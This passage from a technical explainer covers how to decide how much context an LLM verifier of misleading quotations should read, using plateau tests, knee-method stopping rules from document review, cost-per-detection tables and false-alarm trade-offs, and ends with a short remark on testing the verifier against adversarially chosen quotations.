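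Verma's figures allow a similar estimate with known labels. With the stricter prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass 36% of the good citations and 78% of the wrong pages to the larger model. The other 22% of the wrong pages would be missed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro caught only 68% of wrong pages by itself with the same prompt, so it might also have missed many of those. The builder can check this by running both models on every citation and counting the errors that only the larger model catches.

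## Finding where further reading stops paying

A verifier has reached a plateau when reading more would raise its recall by less than the smallest worthwhile gain. To test for a plateau, a builder sets the smallest worthwhile gain before seeing the results, then calculates a confidence interval for the gain from reading further. If the whole interval is below the smallest worthwhile gain, the verifier has reached a plateau. If the whole interval is above it, reading further is worthwhile. If the interval contains it, the test set is too small to tell.

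### Testing the invented example for a plateau

The 8-billion-parameter verifier in the invented example catches 206 of the 300 misleading excerpts with fifty sentences on each side, and 198 with the whole document. Suppose the saved verdicts show that it caught 30 excerpts only with the fifty-sentence window and 22 only with the whole document. The formula for paired comparisons gives a change in recall of −2.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −7.4 to +2.0. The interval rules out gains of more than about 2 points. A builder who had required a gain of 3 points to justify reading further could therefore conclude that the curve has reached a plateau, but one who had required 1 point could not.

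The interval widens as more verdicts change. If 38 excerpts change one way and 30 the other, the counts used earlier for this comparison, the net change is still −2.7 points but the interval's upper limit rises to 2.7.

This is one side of an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the full version, which uses two one-sided tests to reject any effect large enough to matter in either direction. A builder needs only the upper side, because a large fall in recall is also a reason not to read more. Equivalence tests commonly use a 90% interval, and its upper limit here would be 1.3 points. The builder should choose the confidence level in advance too.

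A common mistake is to declare the curve flat because two windows show no significant difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that such a result can mean either that no meaningful difference exists or that the sample was too small to detect one. If the verifier is tested on 60 misleading excerpts and catches 9 only when it reads fifty sentences and 3 only when it reads ten, the gain is 10 points, with a confidence interval from −1 to +21. That gain isn't significant, yet the true gain could be 20 points. With 300 excerpts and the same proportions, the interval would run from 5 to 15 points, and the gain would be significant.

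No test can show that a gain is exactly zero, so the builder has to choose the smallest gain that matters. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with lower back pain, who report feeling "slightly better" when their pain falls by about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Researchers can therefore treat smaller differences as unimportant.

The choice of limit can decide the result. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of several experiments, tested whether effects were small enough to ignore, using a limit of 0.20 standard deviations. One effect was small enough at limits of 0.20 and 0.15, but not at 0.10. Another was small enough at 0.25, but not at 0.20. A builder who picked the limit after seeing such results could report whichever conclusion they preferred.

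Showing a plateau usually takes more excerpts than showing a gain. In the invented example, 52 of 300 verdicts (17%) changed. At that rate, shrinking the margin of error to 2 points would take about 1,660 misleading excerpts. The test could rule out gains above 2 points with 300 excerpts only because measured recall fell.

The builder also has to compare the chosen window with every longer one, up to the whole document, because recall might be flat from 50 to 150 sentences and then rise when the window reaches a section on limitations. If the upper limit on the gain from each longer window is below the smallest worthwhile gain for that window, the plateau is real for this test set. Searching the same data for the shortest window that passes is riskier, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. To reduce this risk, the builder can choose the window on half of the documents and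 run the test on the other half.

### Why a bend in the curve is a poor guide

Many people would instead choose the point where the curve bends, but that point depends on how the chart is drawn, even for the same verifier. One precise version of this rule draws a straight line between the first and last points and chooses the point farthest above it. For the four windows from two sentences to the whole document, with tokens read on an ordinary axis, the rule selects the fifty-sentence window, which is about 23 points above the line. On a logarithmic axis, it narrowly selects the ten-sentence window. It also selects the ten-sentence window on the ordinary axis if the chart includes the result with no window at all.

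A logarithmic axis can also hide diminishing returns completely. If recall rose by five points with every doubling of the text, the curve would be a straight line, even though each gain would require twice as much additional text as the one before.

Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, describes the same problem in clustering, where a program sorts data into a chosen number of groups. Analysts often plot the remaining error against the number of groups and look for a bend, or "elbow". Schubert shows that the plots look much alike whether the data has three clear groups or none. For one data set with three groups, Kneedle, an algorithm for finding bends, chose three when the plot went up to 10 groups but five when it went up to 25. For data from a single normal distribution, it chose four groups with the shorter plot and six with the longer one.

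*The elbow statistic* (2026) uses a significance test, rather than visual judgment, to identify the bend in a clustering curve. A similar test might show that a bend in a verifier's detection curve is more than noise, but the gains beyond a real bend may still justify the extra reading.

### The gain curve and the knee method

Reviewers of large document collections have worked on stopping rules for years. In litigation, lawyers search for documents they must disclose to the other side. In a systematic review, researchers look for every study that bears on a medical or scientific question. In both fields, software can rank the unread documents by likely relevance. A person labels the top ones, and the software uses those labels to improve the ranking. The gain curve, which plots the number of relevant documents found against the number reviewed, rises steeply at first and flattens as relevant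 documents run out.

Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (2016), proposed stopping at the knee of this curve. After s documents, of which R(s) are relevant, their method uses Kneedle's geometric approach to find an earlier point i where the curve bends most. It then divides the slope before the bend by the slope after it:

ρ = [R(i) / i] ÷ [(R(s) − R(i) + 1) / (s − i)]

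The added 1 prevents division by zero when the reviewer has found nothing since the bend. The review stops once s is at least 1,000 and

ρ ≥ 156 − min(R(s), 150).

The required ratio is therefore 6 once the reviewer has found 150 relevant documents. It is higher before that because a slope based on few finds is unreliable. Suppose a reviewer finds 180 relevant documents among the first 500 and 10 more among the next 500. The slopes are 0.36 and 0.022, so the ratio is about 16 and the review stops.

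Cormack and Grossman aimed for at least 70% recall in 95% of searches. On one group of collections, the method reached 70% in 28 of 30 searches, and on the others it did so in 98% to 100% of searches. They chose the required ratio by experience and tuning, so only these results support it. Their alternative, the target method, has a proof. It picks ten relevant documents at random, hides them from the search, and continues until the search has found all ten. A search that had found less than 70% of the relevant documents would be very unlikely to have found all ten. When relevant documents are rare, however, finding the ten by random sampling requires reviewing many documents.

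The knee method was less dependable in later tests. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated 15 stopping methods, each with a range of settings, on 81 data sets. Their version of the knee method reached 90% recall on average, but in a tenth of the runs it stopped at 36% or less. Many gain curves went flat for a while and rose again when the software reached a new cluster of relevant records, and most methods stopped too early, during the flat stretch.

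The results also depend heavily on the required ratio. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, ran the knee method on reviews of medical tests. With a ratio of 2, it found 91% of the relevant studies and spared reviewers 75% of the documents. With the variable ratio, it found all the relevant studies but spared reviewers only 8% of the documents. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, calculated that stopping at the knee cost an average of 2.42 times the minimum for a 70% target, and noted that Cormack and Grossman did not discuss how to adapt the rule to other targets. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, point out that the method also does not indicate what recall reviewers have reached.

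Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, distinguish heuristics such as the knee method from rules with a formal statistical guarantee. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) introduced a rule with such a guarantee in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*. It assumes that the review has missed its recall target, and stops only when the data make that assumption implausible. In simulations by Repke and colleagues, who include Müller-Hansen, this was the only method that never stopped before its target, although it often required far more reading than necessary. The plateau test likewise assumes that a worthwhile gain remains until the data rule one out.

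### Why the knee method transfers imperfectly

Unlike the number of relevant documents found, a verifier's recall can fall as it reads more. If a builder applied the slope ratio to the invented verifier, with tokens in place of documents and the bend at fifty sentences, the term for finds after the bend would be 198 − 206 + 1, or −7. The ratio would be negative and never reach 6, so under this rule the verifier would keep reading because its recall had fallen.

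Reading order also differs, because review software puts the documents most likely to be relevant first, which is why its gain curve tends to flatten. A growing window adds sentences in the order they appear in the text, and a correction in a distant appendix matters as much as one nearby. Windows may therefore show flat stretches followed by a rise more often than ranked documents do.

A third difference is what the user knows when deciding. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* separates retrospective criteria, which require the complete results, from prospective ones, which work during a live review. The knee method is prospective, while the plateau test is retrospective because it needs a test set in which every misleading excerpt is labeled. The plateau test can set a window for future use, but a verifier can't use it to decide whether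 the current excerpt needs more reading.

Yang and colleagues observe that in document review, if a fraction x of the latest batch is relevant, a reviewer must read about 1/x more documents to find the next relevant one. This idea transfers well to verification, where the equivalent is how much more text a verifier must read to detect one more misleading quotation.

### The price of one more detection

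Suppose the invented verifier checks 10,000 excerpts, 2% of them misleading, at an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens. There are 200 misleading excerpts to find. Leaving out the small cost of its short answers, the results are:

| Window (sentences on each side) | Reading cost | Misleading excerpts caught | Cost of each extra detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 78 | – |
| 10 | $17 | 118 | $0.20 |
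| 50 | $57 | 138 | $2 |
| Whole document | $206 | 132 | No gain |

Each figure in the last column compares a window with the one above it. At fifty sentences, the average cost per detection is 41 cents, but the last 20 detections cost $2 each. Reading whole documents costs another $149 and catches fewer excerpts. Even a gain of 2 points, the most that the interval allows, would add only four detections at about $37 each.

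These prices can also set the smallest worthwhile gain:

smallest worthwhile gain = extra reading cost per excerpt ÷ (share of excerpts that are misleading × value of one detection)

If a detection confirmed by a person is worth $25 to the user, reading the whole document instead of fifty sentences pays for itself only if it raises recall by at least 3 points, and the test ruled out a gain that large. Reading fifty sentences instead of ten has to raise recall by only 0.8 points. The measured gain is about 10 points, with a margin of about 5, so reading fifty is clearly worthwhile.

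Where to stop reading depends on how common misleading excerpts are. If only one excerpt in a thousand were misleading, reading fifty sentences instead of ten would have to raise recall by 16 points to be worthwhile. With the same curve, it would then make sense to stop at ten. So a plateau can begin earlier for one user than for another, even with the same verifier and documents.

It also helps to compare a wider window with other ways of finding corrections. Adding headings and definitions to the ten-sentence window raises recall from 59% to about 66% for an extra $2, or about 15 cents per detection. Moving from that option to the fifty-sentence window costs $38 more and catches about six more excerpts, at about $6 each. This 3-point gain is too small for a test set of this size to confirm. Plotting all the options on one cost frontier, with or without the convex hull, makes such alternatives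 easy to see.

### False alarms and the operating point

At a false positive rate of 5%, the verifier wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 faithful excerpts. With the fifty-sentence window it also flags about 138 misleading ones, so nearly four flags in five are false alarms. If a person earning $30 an hour takes three minutes to check each flag, checking them all costs about $940, compared with $57 for the verifier's reading.

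Widening the window barely changes the cost of checking false alarms, because the builder resets the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 5%. A stricter threshold reduces that cost sharply. For example, lowering the false positive rate to 1% might reduce recall with the fifty-sentence window from 69% to 60%. The verifier would then raise 98 false alarms instead of 490, saving $588 in checking, but would catch 120 misleading excerpts instead of 138. The user would save about $33 for each detection lost, so the stricter threshold would be better if a detection is worth $25.

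A builder therefore has to choose the window and the threshold together, and the result is the verifier's operating point. One method is to calculate, for each combination,

value of detections − reading cost − cost of checking false alarms,

and choose the highest total. The plateau test then has to be repeated at the chosen false positive rate, since a threshold that is stricter for faithful excerpts may also make the verifier miss more of the distant corrections.

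A test set large enough to measure a 5% false-alarm rate may be too small to measure a 1% rate. Three false alarms among 300 faithful excerpts are consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.9%, or between about 30 and 280 false alarms in this workload. The resulting uncertainty in the cost of checking would exceed the entire cost of reading. Adding faithful excerpts to the test set would narrow the range, and they are usually easier to collect than misleading ones.

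Averages can also hide an operating point that works badly for some documents. Cormack and Grossman suggest measuring quality with a loss of (1 − recall)², which penalises large shortfalls more heavily than small ones. A verifier with recall of 90% on news and 40% on scientific papers has the same average recall as one with 65% on both, but its average loss is 0.185, compared with 0.123 for the second. The second is probably safer for a user who has to rely on it for both kinds of document.

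The builder should report the stopping rule, whichever one they choose. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 evidence reviews in which software excluded studies without a human check, and found that 57 did not report their stopping rule. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* asks reviewers to state their target recall and how confident they are of having reached it. The builder of a verifier should similarly report the smallest worthwhile gain, the interval for each longer setting and the false positive rate.

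### Flat curves with other causes

A curve can pass the plateau test even when longer text contains corrections that a better verifier or test set would reveal. Four faults can cause this false plateau, and each has its own check.

Wrong labels limit the recall a verifier can reach. If 30 of the 300 excerpts labelled misleading are actually faithful, even a perfect reader will score only about 90%. Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. Suppose 12 of the 400 excerpts labelled faithful in the calibration set are actually misleading, with corrections far from the quotation. A verifier that reads fifty sentences gives them low scores, but one that reads the whole document finds the corrections and gives them the highest scores in the set. The threshold allows only 20 excerpts above it, so these 12 leave room for only 8 that are actually faithful. The true false positive rate drops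 to about 2%, and recall falls with it because the verifier found corrections that the annotators missed.

Such errors are likely in any large test set. Verma's legal analysts, for instance, disagreed with 12% to 16% of the labels they checked. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* warns that its own reference labels probably contain mistakes caused by tired reviewers. To find such mistakes, new readers who can't see the labels can judge the excerpts labelled misleading that the verifier misses at every window, and the excerpts labelled faithful that it scores highest. They should also judge a random sample of the remaining excerpts, because if they check only the verifier's apparent errors, every correction will be in its favour. Some cases will have no right answer because competent readers can disagree about them. The builder can report recall with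 and without these cases.

Recall also stops rising if every correction in the test set is close to its quotation. A set built only from the 195 invented excerpts with corrections within ten sentences would show a plateau at ten, however distant the corrections in future users' documents are. To check for this, the builder can use the distance labels to count the excerpts whose correcting text first comes into view at each step. The step from ten to fifty sentences adds 60 excerpts, and the step to the whole document adds 45. If a step adds none, the curve is flat there because of the test set, and the remedy is to collect excerpts with more distant corrections.

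When coverage rises but recall does not, as in the last step of the invented example, the verifier is failing to use the text it receives. The builder can check this by supplying only the correcting text, which raised the use rate from 0.66 to 0.93. The builder should also look at the token counts for each call, because some software silently cuts off long inputs and the model may never have received the end of the document. The plateau at fifty sentences is therefore a limit of this verifier. It is still a good reason not to give the 8-billion-parameter model more text, but the 70-billion-parameter model gained 9 points from the same step.

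Finally, the correction may lie outside the document, as when later studies fail to replicate the one quoted. The annotators should have excluded such excerpts, but if they missed 30 among the 300, recall would level off at about 90% even for a perfect verifier. When the verifier misses an excerpt even with the whole document, a person can check whether the marked correcting text is in the source and is enough to defeat the claim.

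### When to measure the plateau again

A plateau applies only to the combination of documents, model and writers it was measured on. Suppose users of the invented verifier start submitting quotations from scientific papers of the same length, where only 30% of corrections are within ten sentences and only 50% within fifty. If the use rates stay the same, recall is about 30% with ten sentences, 43% with fifty and 66% with the whole document. Going from fifty sentences to the whole document, which was worthless before, now adds about 47 detections per 10,000 excerpts, at roughly $3 per detection.

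A new model needs a new measurement because it may use long text better or worse than the old one and may score faithful excerpts differently. The same applies when a provider updates a model without changing its name. The builder doesn't need to remeasure the whole curve each time. Testing the current window and the whole document on a fresh sample, with thresholds reset for both, is enough to show whether reading beyond the current window has become worthwhile, though finding the best new window takes further tests.

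An adversary who knows that the verifier reads fifty sentences on each side can choose quotations whose corrections are farther away. In the original test set, such quotations made up only 15% of the misleading ones, so missing them had little effect on the average. If an adversary supplied nothing else, the fifty-sentence window would contain no corrections, and recall would drop to about the 5% that the verifier flags by chance. To measure the plateau under attack, the builder has to tell the adversary which window the verifier uses and let them choose new quotations for each window tested.
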